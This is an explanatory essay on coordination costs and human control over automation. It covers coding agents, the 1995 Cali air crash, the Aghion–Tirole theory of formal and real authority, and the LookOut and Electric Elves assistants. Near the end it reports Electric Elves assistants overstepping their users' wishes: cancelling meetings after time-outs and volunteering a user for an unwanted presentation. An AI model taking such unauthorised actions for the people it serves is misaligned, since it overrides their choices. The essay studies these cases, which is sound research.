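# When asking an AI agent costs less than acting directly: coordination costs and human control

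## Why asking an agent can cost less than acting directly

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as rescheduling a meeting, editing a document or changing a program's code. The term also fits older automation, such as the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. People who work with agents can usually still do the work themselves, and their control over the result depends partly on being able to. But when they make a change themselves, someone has to tell the agent what has changed, and the agent may undo it anyway. When that extra work and risk outweigh the effort of typing a request, a sensible person will send even trivial changes through the agent.

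Coding agents are the clearest examples. They search a software project's files, edit them, run commands and test the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in which 59% did in April 2026.

Suppose one of these developers wants to change a button's label from "Submit" to "Send" while an agent is doing other work on the same project. The developer can open the file and type the new word. This is direct intervention, where a person changes the work without going through the agent. Or the developer can type "change the Submit button to Send" and let the agent do it, which is delegation.

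On the first route, there is still work to do after the word changes. The agent may be relying on a version of the file it read ten minutes ago, and if it rewrites the file from that version, "Submit" comes back. Information that an agent keeps using after the file or the situation has changed is called stale context. A user of the code editor Cursor described this problem in a forum thread, *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, and found it "annoying" to have to tell the agent to reread the files each time. A later post in the thread, however, reports that a newer model picked up manual edits on its own.

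Coordination cost is the time and attention that go into keeping a person and an agent informed of each other's actions and repairing conflicts between them. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which predates coding agents, lists sending signals, staying predictable and monitoring the other's status as work that partners in any joint task must do. It warns that the costs of this work "can easily get out of hand". In its example from an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed it, so the commander called that person to make sure. A programmer who types "I changed the label, please read the file again" is likewise spending time to make sure the agent knows about a change.

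### What each route costs

A person who changes the label directly spends time finding it, changing it, and telling the agent. The agent might also undo the change, which adds the repair time multiplied by the chance of that happening. Asking the agent takes time to phrase the request, wait, and check the result, plus the expected time lost to a misunderstanding.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. A programmer who knows the file needs 10 seconds to find a label, 10 to change it and 40 to tell the agent about the change. If there is still a 20% chance that the agent restores the old label, and the repair takes 180 seconds, that adds 36 seconds on average. Changing the label directly therefore takes 96 seconds on average. Asking the agent to change it takes 15 seconds of typing, 10 of waiting and 20 of checking. A 10% chance of a 120-second correction adds 12 seconds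 on average, for a total of 57.

If there were no agent to keep informed, the programmer would edit by hand and finish in 20 seconds. With an agent, editing by hand adds 76 seconds of coordination. That is longer than asking the agent takes in total, so asking would be faster even if the edit itself took no time.

A second programmer does not know the file and needs 60 seconds to find the label. Acting directly takes this programmer 70 seconds even without any coordination cost, which is more than 57 seconds.

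| Seconds needed (illustrative) | By hand, no coordination cost | By hand, with coordination cost | Asking the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer who knows the file | 20 | 96 | 57 |
| Programmer who must search for it | 70 | 146 | 57 |

Lost familiarity is therefore a separate cause of the same behaviour and needs its own remedy. If a tool detected every manual edit and never overwrote one, the first programmer would go back to editing directly, but the second would still ask the agent. Even the first programmer would benefit little from a partial fix. If edits no longer had to be announced but the tool still undid one in five, editing directly would take 56 seconds, about as long as asking. If edits still had to be announced but the tool never undid them afterwards, it would take 60 seconds.

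The sums don't account for differences in circumstances and tasks. Ten seconds of waiting matters little to someone who has other work to do, while a restored "Submit" that nobody notices for a week may do far more harm than the loss of three minutes. The right spacing between two columns is harder to put into words than a new button label. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that several professional designers found it easier to show such adjustments than to describe them, although designers in an earlier round had stopped stepping in once the agent reverted or misread their edits. Anyone can check whether a button says "Send", but checking a change in how the program computes a tax requires someone who can read the code.

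Checking is also the largest part of the time it takes to ask, at 20 of 57 seconds, and the only part a person can skip. Skipping it reduces the apparent time to 37 seconds, but the misunderstandings remain and surface later.

### Evidence that people make this comparison

Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. One respondent complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". About half (51%) also work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or to practise a skill, which a comparison of time alone would miss. These are self-reports from a sample that the researchers did not intend to be representative. They show which reasons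 developers recognise, but not how often each one decides whether they use an agent.

The same survey suggests that 20 seconds of checking is a low estimate for anything larger than a label. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Respondents most often gave that rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

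An older study, Kirlik's *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), examined the opposite case, in which delegating may take more effort than it saves. In a helicopter simulation, one person flew a scout aircraft and also typed commands to four other craft. The autopilot's designers expected people to turn it on before each spell of typing and take back the stick afterwards, but none of the five solo participants did. Setting a waypoint and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15, so setup could take from a third as long as the typing to twice as long. Kirlik compared this to writing a computer program to multiply 28 by 34. His mathematical model of the task led him to conclude that many participants may have been right not to use the autopilot to offload work.

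One participant flew by hand almost throughout, two left the autopilot on almost throughout, and two switched between them for reasons unconnected with the typing. Kirlik pointed out that when interruptions are frequent, permanent automatic control can be the better policy because it avoids repeated switching. The effort of switching gives people a reason to stay in whichever mode they are already in. Leaving automatic control took about one second in the simulator, but for a programmer with an agent already at work, it is the step that takes the most time and effort.

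### Karpathy's sidebar

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, gave an early account of the habit in the February 2025 post that introduced the term "vibe coding" (reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, 2025). He described asking a coding agent for things like "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half" because he was "too lazy to find it". Padding is the blank space around an element on a page, and halving it himself would have meant finding and changing one number.

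Karpathy asked the agent so that he wouldn't have to search for the place to edit. He doesn't complain in the post about an agent reverting his edits, so he belongs with the second programmer in the table. He had also stopped reading the diffs, the line-by-line listings of what an edit altered, and accepted every change. He noticed that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension as a result. Each unread change makes the next place to edit harder to find, which makes asking the agent again more attractive.

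Karpathy offered this as a way of building throwaway weekend projects, where it may do no harm. Within a year, he was using agents for most of his serious work too. *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that he went from about 80% manual coding in November 2025 to 80% agent coding in December, and that he said his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading. But for code that matters, where errors do more harm, he told people to watch the models "like a hawk", a check he had left out of the weekend projects.

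### Four ways of exercising control

A person can control what an agent produces by changing the work directly, and the calculations above cover only this method. A person can also approve or refuse a single action before the agent takes it, usually in response to a permission prompt. A person can interrupt the agent, which means halting or redirecting it while it is working and then continuing the session. Finally, a person can stop the agent altogether, whether or not it has finished.

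Any of these can serve as an override, a human decision that cancels or reverses what the agent is doing or proposes to do, but they are poor substitutes for one another. Interrupting the agent does not change the button's label to "Send". Approval lets a person choose only among the actions the agent proposes. Stopping discards the good work in progress along with the bad, and it works only if the agent complies or the person has a switch that works without the agent's compliance. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them.

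Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate controls for several of these. The agent works in a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying, and users can interrupt it at any point by pressing Escape (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*). Pressing Escape twice opens a menu for rolling back to an earlier point in the session, according to Anthropic's list of shortcuts. A third control sets which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes each mode as a different tradeoff between convenience and oversight. In Manual mode, a person reviews every action, but in recent versions terminal sessions start in auto mode.

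The effort each of these controls takes can change independently. Editing by hand gets harder as the code becomes less familiar, but pressing Escape still takes a second, so a programmer may interrupt constantly even after giving up editing by hand. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a 2026 framework for research teams that include AI systems, makes a related point about permission. It treats authority as specific to an action, so someone who may approve or stop a piece of work is not necessarily allowed to redirect it.

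Designers have long tried to make it easier to pass control between person and machine. A mixed-initiative interface lets person and software each start, take over or hand back parts of a task. Adjustable autonomy moves decisions between agent and person as circumstances change. Research on adjustable autonomy has produced rules for when an agent should pass a decision to a human. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026), these rules weigh the quality of the decision against delay and coordination costs. An agent deciding whether to ask a person therefore faces a tradeoff similar to that of a programmer deciding whether to ask an agent, and repeated approval requests burden the person who has to answer them.

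### The right to decide and control of the decision

A programmer who sends every change through an agent gives up no rights and can still edit the file directly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A board of directors has formal authority over a company's projects, but the managers who propose those projects often have real authority over them.

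What separates the two is the cost of information. In the model a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent, in the economists' sense) must choose one project from several that look alike. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost that rises steeply with *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e* and recommends a favourite. A boss who knows the values picks the best project, worth *B*. A boss who does not know them approves the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The recommended project is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the two parties' interests agree. The boss's expected payoff is

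*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of learning.

Each extra unit of *E* is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. In an invented example where *B* is 100, α is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, an uninformed boss can expect 72, and knowing the projects' values is worth the remaining 28. If a better subordinate raises α to 0.95 and *e* to 0.99, the uninformed boss can expect 94, and knowledge is worth only 6. The boss then inquires less, approves more, and loses real authority while keeping every formal right. Overload and urgency have the same effect because they make inquiry harder.

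Part of this theory fits software badly, because much of Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation depends on the subordinate being a person with private interests who tries less hard when the boss interferes. But their explanation of why a boss approves proposals unread depends only on the boss, so it still applies when the subordinate is software. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 analysis of AI in management, applies it directly, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Delegation can also reduce what people know, since those who rarely decide have less reason to find things out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes this idea to work by Athey and colleagues.

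Aghion and Tirole also consider what they call contingent delegation, which is close to the arrangement between a programmer and a coding agent. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss may reverse the decision later at a cost. The boss therefore reverses only those decisions whose harm exceeds the cost and accepts the rest. So quick delegation can increase a person's control over the outcome. If correcting a clumsy label by hand takes 96 seconds, a programmer will put up with any flaw that seems worth less than that. If asking the agent takes 57 seconds, the programmer will also fix flaws that seem worth between 57 and 96 seconds. Very often, sending a small change through the agent is efficient and takes away nothing that anyone would want back.

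One sign of weakened control is how unreliable the agent has to become before a person stops using it. In the worked example, the agent misunderstood 10% of requests. If that share rises and everything else stays fixed, the programmer who knows the file goes back to editing by hand once it passes about 43%. The programmer who has to search for a minute keeps asking until it passes 84%, but would have switched at about 21% without coordination costs. Both programmers have the same right to open the file and type "Send" throughout.

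## The 1995 Cali crash: pilots who kept working through the flight computer

On the evening of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 flew into a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived. The aircraft, a Boeing 757, had no faults, and its pilots could take over the steering from its computer at any time. They did so about two minutes before the crash, but they no longer knew where they were and kept trying to find out through the computer.

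The *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, lists four probable causes. The last is the crew's failure "to revert to basic radio navigation" when navigating by computer became confusing and demanded too much work.

### How pilots instruct a flight management system

A flight management system is a computer that navigates an airliner and can steer it. It stores data on the aircraft's performance and on airports, radio beacons and approach procedures around the world. Pilots type in a route as a list of named points, using a keyboard with a small screen. A map display in front of each pilot shows a proposed change as a dashed white line. When a pilot presses the execute button, the line turns solid magenta and the autopilot follows it.

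Pilots can take back some or all of this work. They can set a compass heading for the autopilot to hold, regardless of the stored route, or they can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Both steps are quick, but neither gives the pilots their position. To find it without the computer, they use basic radio navigation, which means tuning in ground beacons, reading bearings and distances, and locating the aircraft on a paper chart.

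### The last seven minutes

The flight had left Miami about two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time, apparently to protect the flight attendants' required rest. The crew planned to land on runway 01, which meant flying past the airport and turning back. The route in the computer led first to Tulua, a beacon more than 30 miles north of the airport.

At 21:34 the controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon, just south of the airport, and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and gave the computer a "direct to" command. By design, the command removed every point between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua, from the displayed route. Boeing had already developed software that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

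A minute later, the controller offered runway 19, which the aircraft could approach straight from the north. The pilots agreed within four seconds. "We'll have to scramble to get down," said the first officer, who was flying. They now had to take the right chart out of its binder and study it, enter the new approach in the computer, compare the entries with the chart, check radio frequencies and recalculate speeds and altitudes. They also had to descend faster, because the new route was shorter, and keep talking to a controller who had no radar. The captain asked once whether there was time to pull out the chart. The cockpit recording contains the sound of rustling pages but no reply.

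The approach chart marked Rozo, a beacon close to the runway, with the letter R, so one of the pilots typed R. The computer listed 12 beacons, the nearest first, and the pilot picked the top one and executed the change. That beacon was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 132 miles away. Rozo wasn't on the list. Colombia had assigned the letter R to both beacons, but the database could file only one of them under R, and the company that supplied both the database and the charts had chosen the one in the larger city. To call up Rozo, a pilot had to type all four letters.

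In later simulations, typing R produced a dashed line that ran off the map to the east-northeast. The pilots could have caught the mistake by looking at the display before pressing the button, and American's rules required them to verify the coordinates and get each other's approval before any such change. Aeronautica Civil attributes the omission mainly to time pressure the pilots had created themselves. Checking was the one step they could skip and still have the computer carry out the command, just as a programmer can accept an edit without reading it.

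The autopilot turned the plane left, roughly 90 degrees off course, and flew it east for about a minute while it continued to descend. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked, "Uh, where are we?" A few seconds later, the captain answered a similar question with "I don't know".

According to *Boeing 757-223*, an account of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the crew then intervened by taking the autopilot off the stored route, setting it to hold a selected heading, and starting a right turn. This stopped the aircraft from flying to Bogotá, but the pilots still had to decide where to go next, and within seconds they had talked about heading for Tulua and then for Cali.

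The aircraft had already passed Tulua. At 21:40:40 the captain complained that he couldn't get it, then offered to "put it in the box", meaning the computer. The first officer wanted to aim for the line of the runway instead, and the captain suggested flying direct to Rozo. But the mountains they had just flown behind now lay between them and the runway. At 21:41:15 an automatic terrain warning sounded. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but 13 seconds later the aircraft hit trees near the top of a ridge, at about 8,900 feet.

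### Why the captain kept trying the computer

The investigators thought it likely that the captain blamed the confusion on his own use of the computer and expected that "continued interaction with it would ultimately clarify the situation". They could only infer this, since the captain died and doesn't say so on the recording, but they had several reasons. The computer's displays often confuse even experienced pilots, and the confusion usually clears up if they keep working at it. Airlines had also taught pilots that the system either works or fails completely, so a pilot whose screens were working would naturally suspect a typing error. And the display did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them, so it did not show why Tulua was so hard to find.

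This persistence could have seemed reasonable at the time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one more try at the computer takes 10 seconds, and that working out the position from beacons and a chart takes 90. Another try is worth making if its chance of success is above 10/90, or about 11%. A captain who is 90% sure that the problem is a typing error, and who expects each try to fix such an error half the time, starts with a 45% chance. Each failure makes a typing error less likely. After five failures, which take 50 seconds, the chance that the next try will work is just below 11%, and the captain should switch to the chart.

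If the captain is 99% sure at the start, the same reasoning allows nine tries, which take 90 seconds. A sensible person takes longer to give up on a computer with a better record.

This calculation includes only time, but at Cali the aircraft also lost height during every try. It descended from 23,000 to 9,000 feet in a little over six minutes between its first call to the Cali controller and its last altitude report. At that average rate, it lost about 370 feet during each 10-second try. The terrain warning came 146 seconds after the first officer asked where they were.

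For most of the flight, the computer saved the crew effort by replacing a good deal of chart work with a few keystrokes. Using it then became harder in stages. After the runway change, the crew had to compare each entry with a chart that used different names for the same places. The points labelled D-21 and D-16 on the chart, for example, appeared in the computer as CF19 and FF19. After the wrong turn, the captain was searching for a point that the computer had dropped from the route and that the aircraft had already passed. Each new attempt took only a few seconds, so trying again seemed easy, but it was unlikely to give him the answer he needed.

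In the button label example, the coding agent relied on an outdated version of a file, but at Cali the pilots were the ones with outdated information. They still thought Tulua was ahead of them, and investigators found no sign that either pilot noticed it had been removed from the display until the aircraft had passed Tulua.

Finding their position without the flight computer would also have taken work, though perhaps less than it seemed. The Tulua beacon is 43 miles from the Cali beacon, and the captain was giving the controller distances from Cali of 38 and then 37 miles. The pilots could have compared those distances with the chart and seen that Tulua was behind them. To see how far east they had strayed, they would also have needed a bearing from the Cali beacon. Even this was a lot of extra work for two pilots who were descending at night and trying to read a new chart. The investigators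 found no evidence that the pilots ever looked at the area chart.

The effort of navigating without the computer can explain why the captain kept typing, but not why the aircraft kept descending. The pilots could have stopped the descent and climbed to a safe altitude without knowing exactly where they were, though they would have given up the quick landing and arrived even later. Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot reconsidered runway 19 after accepting it, and cites research showing that people are reluctant to change a decision they have made.

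### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work when there is little to do and add work when there is already too much. Flight management systems fit this description. They take over navigation during cruise, when pilots have time to spare, but pilots have to reprogram them when a controller changes the runway during descent, while other tasks are piling up. In Kirlik's helicopter simulation, setting up the autopilot could take as long as the typing it was supposed to free time for. A late runway change creates the same difficulty with much less room for error.

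Coordination costs therefore depend on how busy the crew is. A pilot who has used the computer for hundreds of quiet hours has correctly learned that it takes less effort than navigating by hand in those conditions. But the pilot can infer little from that experience about the two minutes after a runway change. Heavy workload also makes the chart harder to use, so a crew that waits until it is busy to compare the computer with the chart will find both difficult.

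Aeronautica Civil cites a 1994 conference paper by Moray, Lee and Hiskes, *Why do people intervene in the control of automated systems?*, for the finding that operators use an automated system more, and rely on it more, as their trust in it increases. This suggests that people take over when their trust falls, and the pilots at Cali had little reason to lose theirs. The computer had carried out every command, and investigators who tested the recovered parts found no recorded loss of function on the last ten flights. The pilots were right to trust that the computer worked, but they were mistaken about how it would interpret R, and years of reliable service had given them no warning of that.

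*Unscheduled Manual Interventions in Automated Process-Control* (Hockey and Maule, 1995) describes a recently automated plant where operators were quicker to step in than the Cali pilots, sometimes overriding the process computer and taking control of the production schedule. Senior managers had suggested in interviews that this was rare and happened only under close supervision, so managers may not know how often operators override automation.

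### Why telling pilots to switch off was not enough

A very similar accident had happened in July 1992, when a Thai Airways Airbus A310 hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were using the flight computer to try to work out where they were. As at Cali, the beacons they were looking for were behind them. American Airlines had used that accident in a training course that well over 95% of its pilots attended. It had also begun telling pilots to use their charts, and to disengage the flight computer partly or completely, when they believed it was adding to their confusion.

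The Cali pilots had probably taken the course. The investigators concluded that warning crews about over-reliance and advising them to turn the automation off were "insufficient", because pilots who have lost track of their situation can't be expected to recognise it. The advice applied only when pilots believed the computer was making things worse, and the captain probably expected it to clarify the situation soon.

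Even so, Aeronautica Civil recommended that the FAA require airlines to train pilots to recognise when the flight computer "becomes an obstacle to the proper conduct of the flight" and to judge when to go back to basic radio navigation. This relies on the kind of judgement that had just failed, although training could make it more dependable than a classroom warning does. Several other recommendations rely less on judgement in the moment. Manufacturers would keep intermediate points on the display after a "direct to" command, names in the computer would match those on the charts as closely as possible, and pilots would have the right charts open before each phase of the flight. The first two would make it easier to work with the computer, and the third would make it easier to work without it.

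### The other causes

The other three probable causes are that the crew planned and executed the approach poorly and made inadequate use of automation, that they continued the approach despite many signs that it was going wrong, and that they were not aware of their height, the terrain or the position of the beacons. Returning to radio navigation earlier would have helped only partly with the last of these, because beacons don't show mountains.

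The map display did not show mountains either. The approach chart marked high points only as dots with elevations, which take time to interpret. The airline's flight plan warned of critical terrain during the descent. But there was no moon that night, and the captain had probably only ever landed at Cali in the dark. The warning system measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it could detect rising terrain only at the last moment.

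The United States later required airliners to carry systems that compare the aircraft's position and projected path with a terrain database. The FAA credits these systems with significantly reducing the worldwide rate of accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The systems warn pilots whether they are navigating by computer or by chart, even if nobody has realised that the crew is lost.

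The crew also made their final climb with the speedbrakes out. These are panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend faster, and the first officer had extended them on the way down. The pilots had few cues that the panels were still out, and American's procedure for escaping terrain did not mention them. An initial study found that if the crew had retracted them one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point of impact and still climbing. It might well have cleared the trees, but according to the FAA, neither Boeing nor the investigators could establish this for certain. In its training manual, Boeing told captains to keep a hand on the speedbrake lever whenever the panels were out in flight, but American had no similar rule.

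### What the FAA advises now

Pilots still have difficulty knowing when to stop using automation, decades after the Cali crash. Werfelman (2022) reports in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the FAA was drafting new advice because crews continued to show weaknesses in managing automation. In October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini told a safety meeting that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*.

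The FAA published the advice it had been drafting as *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding circular of recommended practices for airlines. One of its examples closely resembles the wrong turn at Cali. After a change to the flight computer, the pilot expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft starts rolling left. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle and returns to the intended path by hand. Elsewhere, the circular likewise recommends that crews return to the previous setting or disengage a misbehaving system before analysing the problem.

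This order suits a confused crew better than the advice American gave its pilots. A pilot only has to notice that the aircraft isn't doing what was expected, not decide whether the computer has become an obstacle. But it works only if someone is watching the flight path. At Cali, nobody seems to have noticed the left turn for some time. By then, flying by hand would have stopped the turn, but the crew would have been just as lost.

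The circular also covers what to do when the computer's information looks wrong. A crew at the gate can look for more sources and compare them, but a crew in flight with little time may do better to revert to "a simpler, more conservative choice". The circular advises pilots to check that entries make sense before relying on them. It cites a 2015 airline industry document in which pilots had failed to notice 44% of a sample of errors in entering data and using these systems.

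Airlines have often taught pilots to think of automation in levels and to drop to a lower one when things become confusing. The FAA now advises against defining these levels rigidly, except for everything on and everything off. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on or off separately, so the combinations can't simply be ranked from low to high. If the computer isn't managing a descent properly, for example, a pilot can have the autopilot hold a chosen rate of descent instead. This corrects the path while keeping some of the automation, so it takes less work than going fully manual. The crew of Flight 965 made a similar change when they switched to a selected heading, but they had no reliable idea which heading to select.

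For that reason, the circular's advice on practice matters as much as its advice on switching off. It counts navigating from basic instrument readings, without the moving map or the flight computer, as part of manual flying. It encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, partly because these skills decline without use. This practice makes it easier to work without the computer by the time an emergency requires it. The circular lets the captain decide when to practise, based on weather, terrain, traffic and fatigue, and advises against quotas of manual hours unless scientific evidence supports them.

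It also divides the work so that the two pilots don't both become absorbed in the same problem. One pilot flies and avoids distracting tasks, even when the autopilot is on, while the other monitors and supports. If the flying pilot doesn't respond to two successive warnings about the flight path, the other can take control under the airline's procedures. At Cali, both pilots were trying to work out where they were, and for more than a minute shortly before the crash, neither was monitoring the flight path.

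## LookOut and Electric Elves: assistants that weighed the cost of asking a person

The pilots at Cali had to judge for themselves, while lost, when to stop working through the computer. Over the next few years, two research projects had software help decide who should act. LookOut was a scheduling assistant from Microsoft Research, and Electric Elves was a team of meeting assistants at the University of Southern California (USC). Both compared the cost of bothering a person with the cost of acting on a wrong guess.

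### Shneiderman against Maes

Researchers at the time disagreed about whether software should act on people's behalf at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse each step. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which users narrowed down by dragging sliders for things like length. He argued that people feel in control when they can predict what their actions will do, and will therefore take responsibility for the results. At CHI 97 (1997), the second of the conferences, his side of the debate was announced as the view that most people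 want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents that learned a person's habits and worked while the person did something else. One agent could sell a second-hand CD over two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, and that overloaded people have to delegate. She wouldn't want to do some jobs even with a perfect interface. For example, she would never fix her own car and didn't mind leaving the details to a mechanic.

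Shneiderman and Maes agreed more than the title suggests. Shneiderman accepted that clever algorithms could work out of sight, as they do in a car engine, provided the controls stayed predictable. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must still be able to bypass them. She also kept to applications where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm.

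Answering an audience question about cockpits, Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what automation will do tend to switch it off, but the Cali crew kept typing instead. Maes's condition was that people be able to bypass the agent. The Cali crew could do so, as can a programmer with a coding agent, but neither side of the debate said much about how much effort the bypass takes.

### How LookOut decided when to act

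Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two approaches. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out 12 principles for doing so and illustrates them with LookOut, which ran on top of the email and calendar program Outlook.

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier, a program that sorts texts by patterns in their wording. Horvitz's team trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking.

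When LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It counted relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. The user could then correct the entry and save it.

To decide whether acting is worthwhile, Horvitz scores four outcomes between 0 and 1: the software acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't. Two differences between those scores settle the question. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, compared with leaving the user to do the job by hand. Let *L* be the loss from an unwanted action, compared with leaving the user in peace. If the probability that the user wants the action is *p*, acting gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*L*. The two are equal when

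*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*),

and the software should act only if *p* is above this threshold.

Invented scores can illustrate how the threshold changes. Suppose a correctly filled-in appointment scores 1 and creating it by hand scores 0.4, so *B* is 0.6. Being left alone when there is nothing to schedule scores 1, and an unwanted calendar window scores 0.6, so *L* is 0.4. The threshold is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. If the user is concentrating on something else, the unwanted window might score only 0.1, which raises *L* to 0.9 and the threshold to 60%. A message with a 50% chance of being about a meeting would open the calendar in the first case but not in the second.

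By contrast, the threshold falls when the user is in a hurry. If creating an appointment by hand scores 0.1 instead of 0.4, *B* rises to 0.9, and with *L* back at 0.4 the threshold drops to 31%. Horvitz also mentions screen size. On a larger screen, an unwanted window covers less of what the user is doing, so the software can act on weaker evidence.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking first is usually less helpful than doing what the user wants, but less annoying than doing something the user doesn't want. It is therefore the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is too low to justify acting without asking, but high enough to justify a question.

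In the example with the 40% threshold, suppose asking scores 0.8 when the user wants an appointment and 0.9 when the user doesn't. Asking then has the highest expected score when the probability that the user wants an appointment is between 20% and 60%. LookOut would ask in that range, do nothing below it, and act above it.

Suppose questions become slightly more annoying, and both of their scores drop by 0.1. The lower limit rises and the upper limit falls, both to 40%, so there is no longer a middle range in which the software asks. A message with a 45% chance of being about a meeting, which would have led to a question, now leads straight to an appointment. For a user who finds questions tiresome, the software therefore asks less and also acts on weaker evidence. It decides alone because consulting the person is a nuisance, whereas the programmer in the label example delegated because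 keeping the agent informed took effort.

Whoever sets these scores therefore has a good deal of control over the software. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two limits directly. Raising the upper limit to 100% would in effect prevent LookOut from acting without asking.

### Keeping a wrong guess cheap

Horvitz assumed that the software would often guess wrong, and several of his principles are meant to make wrong guesses matter less. For example, people should be able to start or stop the service easily. LookOut kept an icon on the screen that the user could click to start the service when the software hadn't offered it. To turn down an offer, the user could close the message or, in a version with speech recognition, say something like "not now". If the user didn't answer, LookOut withdrew the question after a while.

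Users could also keep LookOut in manual mode and have it show a red tick whenever it would have acted. Hovering over the icon brought up a summary of what it would have done. This let a cautious person compare its guesses with their own for a few weeks before letting it act.

Another principle is to do less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Even when it guessed the wrong hour, it usually opened the calendar near the right page.

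The most important principle for coordination costs is that people should be able to refine the result directly. LookOut filled in an ordinary appointment form and then stopped, so a user could change 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. without informing anyone or worrying that a program still running might change it back. LookOut also learned from users who ignored it. If someone opened the calendar by hand soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a new example of one about scheduling, without the user having to tell it anything.

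That was easier to arrange for a task that took seconds than it is for an agent that edits the same files for hours. Horvitz also offers little evidence about control. To time LookOut's offers of help, the project measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that longer messages needed a longer pause before the offer, up to a limit. But Horvitz reports no trial that compared LookOut with scheduling by hand.

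### Electric Elves and the person who didn't answer

LookOut could safely drop an unanswered question because the only result was that the user still had to make the appointment, but an unanswered question in Electric Elves could leave a room full of people waiting.

Electric Elves started running in June 2000 at USC's Information Sciences Institute, where a research group used it for its own meetings. Each member had an assistant called Friday, which communicated with its user through a desktop computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld. Friday could postpone meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. It used GPS to estimate whether the user would be late. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes a day when the group's leader, Milind Tambe, was stuck in traffic after going to the airport to collect a visitor. His assistant detected the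 delay and postponed the meeting without any action from him.

The first version was less dependable. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that each time a decision came up, Friday asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. If the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other participants sat in the meeting room.

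The researchers then added a time limit. If the user hadn't answered within five minutes, Friday made the decision. Once the system was running around the clock, its mistakes became more serious:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another ran out of time waiting for its user and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
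- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but the rule took no account of the other participants.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

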